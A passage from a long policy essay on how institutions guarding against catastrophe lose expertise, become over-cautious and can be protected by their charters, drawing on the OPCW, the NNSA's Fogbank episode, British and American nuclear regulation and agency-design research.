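Member states have since loosened the rule twice. In November 2023 the OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the policy might limit how well the Secretariat could do its job. It allowed the Director-General to extend contracts one year at a time, for up to three years, in at most ten posts at once. Governments could not agree on letting former staff return. Gordon and Ward Neiman report that opponents feared this would further disadvantage under-represented regions. Former staff come from countries that already had people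 in the organization, so rehiring them for their skills can also preserve an existing imbalance.

In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) accepted rehiring after all, for up to 20 posts at a time. Former staff normally have to wait three years and can return only once, for another seven-year term. The OPCW has 300 posts subject to the limit, so full use of both exceptions would cover a tenth of them.

The evidence that tenure limits have harmed either inspectorate is mostly opinion. The head of the International Renewable Energy Agency, which has a similar policy, told its members that the policy made the agency "very vulnerable to losing valuable institutional knowledge" (IRENA's *Report of the Director General Staff Tenure Policy*), but the head of any organization may want more freedom to keep good staff. The OPCW's admission carries more weight because it came from the governments that impose the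 limit, though they admitted only that the limit may cause problems.

The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapons in July 2023. Anyone who was working at the OPCW then and is subject to its seven-year limit on service must leave by July 2030, unless granted an exception. After that, few OPCW inspectors will have watched a state destroy a large stockpile. If another state declares one, the organization may have to relearn how to verify its destruction.

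### Fogbank

The best-documented case of lost knowledge at a guardian institution concerns a classified material code-named Fogbank. Factories made it in the 1980s for American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed more Fogbank.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the NNSA had kept few records of how to make the material. Almost all the staff who knew how to produce it had retired or left, and workers had dismantled the production facilities except for a small pilot plant. The NNSA knew this was among the biggest risks to the programme, and it sensibly planned to open a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant to relearn the process in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case both failed.

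The agency carried out none of these as planned. The factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when the money went to other weapons, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned. The NNSA dropped the substitute early, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because the agency was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

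In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. The laboratories and factories made an emergency effort but did not solve them in time, so the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to the substitute. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, including maintaining its technicians' skills.

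Some observers took the delay as proof that American nuclear expertise was eroding. A 2009 blog post from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work*, replied that GAO had described terrible management, not a lack of expertise. The dates support this reply. GAO noted that the factory's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly, and thought the agency might have avoided the delay by following its plan.

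The NNSA denied having lost the recipe for Fogbank. In a statement in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed its problems to the ordinary difficulties of starting to make a complex material, but conceded that retirements had complicated the work. It said that it had solved all the problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old.

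Both explanations are probably right. A late factory might have caused little trouble if the people who knew the process had still been there, and their successors might have relearned it before the deadline if the factory had opened on time. Lost experience also caused some of the bad management. The factory was the first new manufacturing facility at its site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and prepare the equipment.

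Better records might not have been enough. According to Los Alamos's own account of the recovery, the people who originally made the material did not know that one feature of their process was essential, so they could not have written that down or mentioned it in an interview.

The damage was limited. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited, but the $69 million was at most about 3 percent of any NNSA estimate for the whole programme. The agency also found out that it had lost the knowledge, because a factory's failure to produce usable material is obvious. An inspectorate that has forgotten how to recognize suspicious purchases will not notice the ones it misses.

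### After the last test

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Laboratory staff have gained other kinds of experience since then, but no new designer has checked a prediction against the result of a full test. Experience of this kind can only shrink, whereas in the model it settles at a steady level. If 5 percent of the staff left each year, about 60 percent of those who had worked on tests would remain after ten years and about 17 percent in 2026, and retirement makes the real figure lower. A designer who started at 25 and had completed ten years' training by 1992 would now be 69.

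The laboratories responded in part by teaching. In the 1990s Los Alamos set up classified graduate-level courses for designers, and Sandia began a programme for veterans to teach newer staff. Both gave veterans a chance to teach before they left, but the number of graduates does not show whether their judgment is as good as their teachers'.

Explicit knowledge has also improved. In 2000 computer models were not good enough to establish that a substitute for Fogbank would work as well as the original. By 2007 they were good enough for the NNSA to start developing one. The laboratories have powerful new experimental machines, and they check their models against data from old tests. Physicists in 2026 may therefore understand some things better than the designers of the 1980s did, even though they have never seen a test. But they still have to decide when to trust the models, and they can no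 longer run a full test to find out.

According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), the NNSA is running five weapon modernization programmes while rebuilding its factories, and its officials call this their busiest period in three decades. Recruits can learn on these projects, but the work also takes up the time of the people who could teach them.

GAO's main finding was that the NNSA does not know how many more scientists, engineers and technicians it needs, or what they will cost. A 2022 review had recommended that the agency plan for both buildings and people. The agency's plan, finished in July 2024, ranked 46 investments in scientific facilities over 20 years but left out the cost of the extra staff.

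The NNSA had asked its sites for estimates. They replied that they would need another $1.2 billion a year for staff, more than the agency had expected to spend on people, equipment and facilities combined. Officials had some reason for thinking the figure unreliable, since the laboratories had understood the request differently and some had counted staff under equipment and materials. But the agency then published its plan for buildings without getting a better estimate of staff costs. In July 2026 GAO recommended a proper analysis, and the NNSA described steps it would take.

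A shortage of expertise among overseers can be just as damaging. The NNSA's federal employees supervise about 59,000 contractor staff, and the armed forces check the work on their own weapons. During the refurbishment of the B61 bomb in the 2000s, the Air Force officer responsible for daily oversight lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job. GAO found that the Air Force did not object that tests were missing until the NNSA had finished most of its testing and was preparing for full production. The Air Force later gave the job to a nuclear engineer supported by more than 30 specialists.

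The NNSA has been slower to learn from Fogbank. GAO made nine recommendations in 2009 and eventually closed seven as implemented. The other two were for realistic schedules and for better coordination between the managers who build factories and those who refurbish weapons, both of which had failed with Fogbank. GAO found the scheduling problem again in several later programmes.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

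Practising the work has the most direct evidence behind it. When the NNSA resumed work at the Fogbank pilot plant in 2004, staff learned by making small amounts of the material that certain techniques strongly affected its quality, and they changed the process. But practice costs money even when there is nothing urgent to produce, which is why the pilot plant lost its funding. A treaty inspectorate could give new inspectors similar practice by having them search a site where colleagues had hidden evidence, then counting what they missed.

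The evidence for apprenticeship is mainly what designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi and what happened when nobody passed on the skill of making Fogbank. Nobody has compared similar groups of designers who trained with and without a mentor. Still, if it takes ten years to train someone, the successor has to start ten years before the expert retires, and the institution has to pay both of them in the meantime. A seven-year limit makes an overlap that long impossible. The OPCW can make exceptions to keep a few teachers longer, and its Director-General must report every year on how the exceptions affect performance. Those reports could provide better evidence if they measure the quality of inspections as well as the number of vacancies filled.

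Archives are necessary but not enough. The laboratories still use old test data to check new programs, and missing records made Fogbank harder to produce. But one of MacKenzie's sources said that production documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy. Workers learned to supply the missing details themselves.

Interviews with departing staff have the weakest support. They are cheap and can preserve the reasons for old decisions, which files often omit. But people can only describe knowledge they are aware of having, and the original makers of Fogbank did not know which part of their process mattered. An institution can find some of these gaps by having newcomers do the job alone from the records while veterans are still around to spot their mistakes.

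## Over-caution and the build-up of procedure

A regulator with a clear purpose and plenty of experts can still fail the public by being too strict. If it refuses a safe reactor, or takes a decade to approve one, people go without the electricity it would have produced or get it from gas instead. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can name the victims.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a project brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and does harm *H* if it ends in disaster, and the chance of disaster is *p*. On average, approving it is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, and refusing it is worth nothing. Society should therefore approve the project when

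*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 99, the threshold is 1 percent. If officials would take the full blame for a disaster but feel only a tenth of the benefit that the public loses when they refuse, their threshold falls to 0.1/99.1, or about 0.1 percent. They would then turn down a project with a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, even though its expected net benefit to the public is 0.5, half of the full benefit.

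Officials who feel the whole benefit but only a tenth of the harm make the opposite mistake and approve any project with less than about a 9 percent chance of disaster. If they approve one with a 5 percent chance, the public loses 4 on average, eight times the loss from the wrongful refusal.

A taskforce on British nuclear regulation, led by the economist John Fingleton, attributed much of the sector's caution to unequal incentives. Fingleton wrote that "the system punishes failure but cannot reward success" (Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*). He cites an independent study that found staff at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) said they were open-minded but in practice valued protecting the organization's reputation and avoiding risk.

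British law also favours safety in this calculation. When the ONR judges a particular safety measure, it cannot count wider benefits such as the 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year that Fingleton estimates one large reactor could save. Operators must also adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For a planned plant that only just meets the basic safety level, regulators have taken this to mean a cost ten times the benefit. These rules have much the same effect as the officials' bias in the example, but they are deliberate. Favouring safety can be reasonable when nobody knows *p* precisely and the people at risk are not the ones who profit.

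Fear of blame does not always make regulators cautious. If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, an official who spends five years in a post has only about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing it, while an angry company may complain immediately. This helps explain how NISA in Japan and the NRC at Davis-Besse could be too lenient.

An agency's duties also affect how cautious it is. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010) recounts that in 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, feared that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry before it got started. The commission later permitted construction of a fast breeder reactor in Michigan despite the reservations of its own expert advisers.

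### How rules accumulate

The same unequal blame discourages officials from repealing rules. After an accident, investigators usually recommend a new rule. An official who later repeals it gets little credit if nothing goes wrong and much of the blame if something does. Rules therefore tend to build up, which can lead to ossification, where an agency has so much procedure that it can hardly change its rules or make decisions in a reasonable time.

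The best-known argument that this had happened to American agencies is law professor Thomas McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). An agency normally makes a binding rule by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and then issuing a final version. McGarity argued that extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews had burdened this process, and that agencies were starting to look for ways around it.

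He put most of the blame on the courts. From the early 1970s, judges began to take a "hard look" at new rules. They expected agencies to explain their decisions in detail, consider alternatives and justify any departure from past policy. Staff responded by assembling enormous records so that their rules would survive a lawsuit. Presidents added reviews of their own, including cost-benefit analysis of major rules.

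The federal road safety agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall, and it largely gave up writing rules in favour of recalling defective cars. An institution that guards against catastrophe could not safely make that switch, because a recall comes after the defect has reached the public.

Repealing a rule usually takes the same procedure as making one, so heavy procedure can keep outdated rules in place but also protect good ones. In 1983 the Supreme Court used judicial review to stop the road safety agency from scrapping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts.

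### Testing the ossification thesis

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) examined all active federal agencies that wrote rules from 1983 to 2006 and found that they issued many rules fairly quickly. McGarity's argument implies that they should have issued fewer rules, and taken longer over them, once the new procedures arrived. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time.

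Those data began after ossification was supposed to have set in, so they could not show what the procedures had changed. For *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) therefore collected nearly 2,800 proposed rules that the Department of the Interior had published from 1950 to 1990. The department's average yearly output of proposed and final rules was more than 50 percent higher after 1975 than in the two decades before. Only three of the department's nine agencies that existed in both periods issued fewer rules, and one of them, the Bureau of Mines, had lost its safety duties to another agency.

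Yackee and Yackee called the evidence for ossification, the slowing of rulemaking by added procedure, mixed and relatively weak. But a count of rules gives listing an endangered species the same weight as rewriting a safety standard. For example, the number of rules issued by the Fish and Wildlife Service rose by more than 170 percent, largely because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 required it to decide which species to protect. The number of other rules it issued held steady at about 16 a year.

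The time between a proposal and a final rule can also understate how long the rule took, because an agency that expects a lawsuit may do years of work before it publishes anything. Yackee and Yackee partly addressed this in their earlier study by also measuring from the advance notices that agencies sometimes issue, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). The law professor Richard Pierce was unpersuaded, and replied that a "veritable army" of people who knew particular agencies well thought ossification caused serious problems (GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*).

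Both sides may be right about different rules. Yackee and Yackee accept that some important rules stall, as in the long and unsuccessful attempt to regulate strain injuries at work. A guardian may need only a few difficult rules, so the average is of little use to it. But even a difficult rule can be completed. In 1972 the AEC began a rule on the emergency systems that cool a reactor core after an accident. The hearings lasted 18 months and produced over 20,000 pages of testimony, but the commission finished the rule about two years after starting it and applied it to existing reactors.

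### Licensing American reactors

Nuclear licensing did slow down dramatically. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had to prepare its own environmental assessments, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Licensing stopped for 18 months. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, compared average review times before and after the ruling:

| Type of licence | Issued before the ruling | Under review at the time | Application filed later |
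|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | 14 months | 40 months | 33 months |
| Operating licence | 21 months | 46 months | 82 months |

The ruling does not explain all of this, because reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s. The figures for operating licences also exaggerate the regulator's part in the delays. Staff reviewed those applications during construction, so a builder who ran out of money could lengthen the "review" by years.

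Some of the extra review time may have made reactors safer. Benson examined the reports of minor safety problems that 115 reactors filed between 1984 and 2020. Reactors whose operating licences had taken 1 percent longer to review filed about 0.4 percent fewer reports, after allowing for age, size and other differences. At that rate, the roughly fourfold rise in review times would correspond to 42 percent fewer reports. Benson found no such link for longer reviews of construction permits, or for the number of amendments to safety documents or filings by state governments.

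Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement, and it is uncertain how well minor incidents indicate the risk of a meltdown. In his data, the typical reactor also filed 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. Better operation of the plants after the reviews seems to have achieved more than the reviews did.

An earlier study by Cohen (1979), which Benson reviews, found that hearings took about 11 months longer when opponents raised the risk of accidents. Purely procedural objections had no clear effect. Cohen concluded that delays came mainly from regulators' own doubts about safety, which suggests that a simple time limit would have cut short some of the most useful work.

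### What made reactors expensive

Licensing fees are a small part of the cost of a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges roughly $300 an hour for review, so even 100,000 hours would cost $30 million. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost around $35 billion. The NRC took about four years to license them, but construction then took more than a decade.

Regulation can add far more through delays and design changes. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. Regulation's share is hard to measure because new safety rules may have created some of the extra supervision.

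Builders also caused problems for themselves by starting construction before they had finished the design. The American plants that shared a standard design needed fewer amendments to their safety reports than other plants of their time, though Benson warns that there were too few such plants for a firm conclusion. South Korea went further and built a few designs repeatedly, and Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus reported in 2016 that its costs had fallen over time.

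### The British taskforce

Britain has not completed a reactor since 1995, and Fingleton's taskforce called the country the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. The prime minister announced the taskforce in February 2025, and it delivered 47 recommendations that November.

One of the best examples of over-caution is a radiation target. British guidance treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable for members of the public. The standard model of radiation risk assumes a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert at any dose. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year, a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

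Defenders of the target say it is only the point at which inspectors should stop asking for improvements. Fingleton replies that companies and inspectors treat it as a goal. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had barely changed. Rules can therefore tighten after good performance as well as after accidents.

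Over-caution can have absurd results. During a review of a Japanese reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that cut the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. Under the standard model of radiation harm, that lowers a person's yearly risk of fatal cancer by about five in a billion. Even if a million people had each received the full reduction, the filters would have prevented about one death every 200 years.

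Companies often add such features because they expect the regulator to want them. One told the taskforce that it had rejected a cheaper manufacturing method because the regulator would not have liked it, but the regulator said nobody had asked it. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for less elaborate earthquake protection at a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

Paperwork has grown as well. A 1988 review found that four-fifths of British environmental assessments had fewer than 100 pages. The assessment for the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant has 31,401 pages, and Sizewell C's has 44,260. Developers write at such length partly to protect themselves in court. Opponents have brought seven legal challenges against the two projects.

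The taskforce's most famous example is weaker than it looks. Hinkley Point C is to have three systems to protect fish, at a cost of £700 million. Fingleton says they would save a few hundred fish a year at most, including less than one salmon. But *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) attributes that small saving to just one of the systems, a set of underwater loudspeakers, which Fingleton says would cost £50 million. If Carbonez is right, the £700 million would also protect fish that Fingleton's estimate leaves out.

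Other parts of the evidence are hard to check because the taskforce, to let people speak freely, did not cite the submissions behind its case studies. It also took the government's support for nuclear power as given. According to CMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce publishes Interim Report on UK nuclear regulatory system* (2025), the taskforce said in its interim report that some countries build nuclear power for about half of Britain's cost, mainly because they regulate better. A coalition of 25 civil society groups said the interim proposals lacked "credibility and rigour" (e-mc2.gr's *UK ‘most expensive place’ to build nuclear power, review finds*).

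In its final report, the taskforce acknowledges causes other than regulation, including slow ministers, near-monopoly companies with little reason to control costs, and the habit of treating every plant as a new project. Projects in Finland, France and the United States also ran far over budget, under different regulators. The taskforce makes a strong case that some British safety spending is wasteful, but it does not show how much of the total cost comes from that waste.

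### A comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators face the same two errors, since patients can die from taking a bad drug or from waiting too long for a good one. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In exchange, the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews, which became much faster. In 2008 Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

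However, the deadlines may have harmed safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. This suggests that hiring reviewers is a safer way to save time than hurrying them. Since 2025, the NRC has been doing nearly the reverse, with tighter deadlines and fewer staff.

Unlike many institutions that guard against catastrophe, the drug agency can also correct a mistake after limited harm, by withdrawing a bad drug, and learn from it. It can therefore reasonably approve more drugs on incomplete evidence.

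### When the harm is catastrophic

The case against caution weakens as the possible harm grows. If *B* stays at 1 but *H* rises from 99 to 9,999, the correct threshold falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. A refusal that looks timid to the developer may then be right, because wrongly approving a project can do nearly 10,000 times as much harm as *B*, the most that can be lost by wrongly refusing it.

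It is also harder to show that a project meets the stricter threshold. As with reactor meltdowns, it would take a very long clean record to prove that the risk is so low, so a regulator must usually rely on experts' analysis of how the project could fail.

This makes it more important to use the experts' time well. Lowering *p* by 0.01 percentage points is worth (*B* + *H*) × 0.0001, which is 0.01 when *H* is 99 but 1, the project's entire benefit, when *H* is 9,999. On some British sites, scaffolding is checked to nuclear standards even though it has no bearing on nuclear safety. If an engineer spends a month on such checks and could have found a fault of that size instead, the public loses 100 times as much with the larger hazard as with the smaller one.

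A strict threshold therefore justifies refusing risky projects and demanding good evidence, but not procedures that leave *p* unchanged. Officials may disagree about which procedures those are, because nobody can measure *p* directly. They could at least check whether a procedure has ever changed a design or a decision, and compare what experts found by following it with what the same experts found when they were free to look elsewhere.

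Long delays can even raise the risk. Twenty-two years passed between the start of Sizewell B and the start of construction at Hinkley Point C, during which Britain lost skilled builders and expert regulators. Fingleton found that inexperienced staff fall back on written guidance and make overly cautious decisions. Excessive caution can thus help drive away the people who know when caution is unnecessary, as well as those who can recognize a real danger.

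### How delay costs a guardian its support

Ministers and companies can see when a power station is late, but not when an accident has been avoided. A slow regulator therefore gives its opponents an easy argument, and it also loses allies who care about safety but want the project built. In the United States, frustration with slow licensing helped bring about the political remaking of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

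The UK government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) says that this is "not deregulation". The government plans to define gross disproportion in law and set up a commission to settle disputes between regulators. It will also give the ONR a statutory objective to further the government's goals for growth, climate and national security.

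That objective would correct the bias in the two-error calculation, because officials could then count the benefits of a project. But it would also move the ONR closer to the old AEC's double role. Much will depend on whether the ONR can still refuse a plant that ministers badly want.

Reform has itself been slow. The Centre for British Progress judged that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the end of September 2026 (reported in Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Fingleton had warned that many people in the system could block change and few had reason to push it through.

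The regulators have begun to make some changes themselves. In September 2026 the ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers how they were speeding up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). The ONR has also said in a published policy that the "good practice" its inspectors refer to is not prescribed in law. A regulator that removes useless procedure early can choose what to keep. If it waits until politicians lose patience, they may impose a single deadline on every review, including those that find real faults.

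## Rules that protect the mission

Founders can write protections into a guardian institution's charter if they foresee that politicians, an industry or neglect may ruin it. In a 1996 article, La Porte and Keller listed the conditions they thought such an institution needs.

To sustain will, they wanted a written goal of keeping to the spirit of the original agreement, leaders publicly committed to it, strong norms of persistence among the staff, and outside groups able to press the institution when it slackens. To sustain capacity, they wanted skilled people, ways to pass on their knowledge to successors, analysts who study how today's decisions will affect the future, and ways to detect and repair failures early.

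La Porte and Keller proposed this framework but did not test it. Some of it is close to true by definition, since an institution whose staff have strong norms of persistence will tend to persist. Some evidence supports the condition about outside groups. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, review a study by Daniel Schwarcz of programmes that give consumers a formal voice in regulation. The study suggests that these programmes work best when the representatives agree on what they want and have both expertise and public legitimacy.

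A legislature can decide who appoints a guardian institution's leaders, how long they serve, who pays for the work and what the work is, though it cannot enact norms. Most of these rules protect the institution's will to carry out its mission. They do much less for its capacity, because a law that guarantees a commissioner seven years in office does not ensure that anyone on the staff understands metallurgy.

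### Why founders bind their successors

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why a legislature often cannot simply correct an agency that departs from the law.

Their argument works even with a single scale of strictness, from 0 (no regulation) to 100. Suppose the House of Representatives wants 20, the Senate 60 and the president 100, and each prefers policies closer to its ideal. There is no law yet, so policy stands at 0. The House will accept anything up to 40, which is as far from 20 as 0 is. The three agree on 35.

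Now suppose the agency enforces the law at only 30. The Senate and the president want 35 back, but the House prefers 30 to 35 and blocks them. If the agency slips to 10, everyone wants a stricter policy, but the House will accept nothing above 30. The new law will fall between 20 and 30, so the original bargain is lost even though nobody has changed their mind. McCubbins and colleagues note that the result is less clear-cut when politicians and agencies deal with each other repeatedly.

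Some scholars have concluded that a legislature has to bind an agency before it acts, largely through procedure. In 1977, for example, Congress required the EPA to keep a fuller written record and explain its reasons more clearly when it set air pollution rules. Open procedures also let the people a law is meant to help see what the agency is doing and complain. With these "fire alarms", legislators don't have to supervise the agency constantly.

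The evidence that procedure favours the intended group is mixed. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays to doctors. After inviting comments, the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, adds that an interest group will not raise the alarm about an agency if the two have reached an agreement. Many of the people a guardian protects also cannot complain, because they have not been born yet.

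In 1989, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle replied to McCubbins and colleagues that founders should also fear later legislatures. A new majority can change what an agency does without repealing its law, by cutting its budget or pressuring its leaders. Gersen calls this legislative drift, as opposed to the bureaucratic drift that McCubbins and colleagues had described.

Protecting an agency's mission from later legislators tends to leave it more exposed to drift by the agency's own staff, and vice versa. If legislators can easily punish an agency for straying from its mission, their successors can use the same powers, and may want to punish it for staying faithful. If nobody can punish the agency, its staff can change the mission as they like. The more founders expect to lose power, the more they should prefer to insulate the agency from political control. Consistent with this, Craig Volden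 found that American state legislators made more use of insulated boards when their political future was less certain.

MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, describe how a party that briefly controls both Congress and the presidency can guard against both dangers. The party can give a friendly administration broad powers and set deadlines so that the rules are written while the coalition lasts. But a guardian's hardest rules may take longer to write than the coalition lasts.

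### Terms, appointments and money

Fixed terms are meant to stop a government from dismissing officials over an unwelcome decision, and staggered terms are meant to stop it from replacing all of them at once. The length of the delay depends on how many seats the government needs for a majority and how often terms end. The NRC's five commissioners serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year. A president who inherits two commissioners of the same party needs only one more for a majority, and may get it within a year or two. Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board, which has the same number of members and the same staggered terms.

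The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. If nobody left early, a new president would need about seven years to fill four of the seats, but many governors leave early. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a fixed term probably gives a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission no protection from dismissal.

Fixed terms have drawbacks even when they are respected. They keep incompetent officials in office along with brave ones. An official with a renewable term has a reason to please whoever decides on the renewal, and one with a non-renewable term has to think about the next job.

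A supermajority rule for appointments prevents one party or bloc from choosing a guardian's head alone. The IAEA's Board needs a two-thirds majority to choose a Director General. The rule still allowed it to choose Yukiya Amano in 2009, by 23 votes to 11 with one abstention, though many members thought he was close to Washington. A supermajority rule also lets a minority keep a post empty. The World Trade Organization goes further and requires consensus to appoint judges to its appeals body. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case.

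Nobody seems to have measured whether supermajority appointment keeps an institution faithful to its mission. The closest evidence is on rules that limit how many members of a commission may belong to one party. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) studied 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 to see whether protections from the president made them last longer.

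He modeled the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so a feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected lifetime by e^*b*. The coefficient for party balance was 1.16, which makes the lifetime about 3.2 times as long, other things being equal. The table converts four of his estimates this way.

| Protection | Agencies with it | Expected lifetime multiplied by | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
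| Creation by statute | 42 percent | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | 39 | 4.1 | 1.5 to 11 |
| Fixed terms | 59 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Limits on members from one party | 23 | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9.4 |

The ranges are wide because few agencies had these features. Fixed terms had the weakest effect, and the data are compatible with no effect. Agencies run by a board or commission lasted only about half as long as others, but the estimates imply that fixed terms and party balance together more than offset this.

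All of this concerns survival, but an agency can survive while neglecting its mission. Lewis thinks that agencies insulated from the president survive because their policies stay closer to what Congress wants. He had to assume that their policies stay closer, because no measure of policy works across so many agencies. Even if he is right, Congress may not want what an agency's founders wanted.

Secure funding is meant to stop a government from quietly underfunding a guardian. The exemption in the table secures funding only partly, because most of the exempt agencies still depended on somebody's yearly decision. Funding is more secure when legislators do not vote on it each year. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it let the bureau draw what it needed from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap. But a guaranteed budget does little if the person in charge does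 not want to spend it. In February 2025 a new acting director declined to draw any money for the next quarter. That summer Congress also cut the cap by nearly half.

Fees from the regulated industry also reduce dependence on legislators, but the regulator's income then rises and falls with the industry's fortunes. A regulator funded by fees for reviewing new reactors has a financial reason to want companies to keep proposing them. A levy on every operating plant, at a rate fixed by law for several years, would weaken that link. But a secure budget from any source removes one of the few ways to discipline a guardian that has grown lazy.

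### A narrow purpose

A statute that gives a guardian one purpose makes it harder to add other duties and easier for outsiders to notice neglect. An agency with conflicting purposes can look captured. Christopher Carrigan's study of the American offshore drilling agency, which Moss and Carpenter summarize, found that legislators had given it potentially incompatible aims. Gersen reports other scholars' related argument that founders can control an agency in advance only if they give it clear guidance, intend the arrangement to last and can rely on the courts to enforce it.

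An agency can also use narrow wording as an excuse not to act. Gersen gives two examples of agencies that denied having powers, contrary to the common assumption that agencies try to expand. The EPA insisted that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it could not regulate tobacco. It later reversed its position, but the Supreme Court held in 2000 that the agency lacked this power, and Congress did not grant it until 2009.

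Founders can reduce this risk by defining the harm narrowly and its causes broadly. If a law requires a guardian to prevent large releases of radiation, rather than to inspect pressure vessels, it will still apply to a reactor that nobody has invented yet. But the broader wording leaves more to the guardian's judgment, which gives the guardian more room to drift.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

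The US Atomic Energy Commission first tried to manage the conflict between its duties to promote and regulate nuclear energy by reorganizing itself. In 1961 it put regulation under its own director, separate from the general manager who ran development, and in 1963 it moved the two staffs to different places. The same commissioners still oversaw both. By 1973 the commission itself was asking for the two duties to be separated by law.

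President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. On 19 January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development. In 1977 development passed to the Department of Energy, and Congress abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Abolishing the committee probably mattered as much as separating regulation from development, because a single committee that favoured the industry would otherwise have continued to supervise the NRC.

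The NRC (2014) credits the separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but it is not an impartial judge of its own founding. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island reported in 1979 that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices. This is unsurprising, since much of the NRC's staff had come from the old agency, and the act of Congress that moved them could not change how they thought.

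Separation removed an official duty to help the industry, and it gave the regulator leaders who could refuse a reactor without undermining their own programme. It also lasted. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) ends its history in the early 1980s, when both the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them. But nobody can say how many accidents separation prevented, because there is no comparison case in which the United States kept the old commission. Events since 2025 have shown that a president can bring promoter and regulator together again without merging them.

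Separation also has a drawback, because no one on either side has to weigh both benefits and risks. A regulator that is held responsible only for accidents is more likely to be overcautious, and the promoter can treat safety as another agency's problem.

### Several regulators, and limits on later jobs

Founders can also divide the regulator. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that this makes collusion harder. A single agency that knows everything about a plant can hide a great deal, so it is worth bribing. If one agency knows only about the plant's equipment and another only about its finances, each can hide less, and the company has to strike a secret bargain with both.

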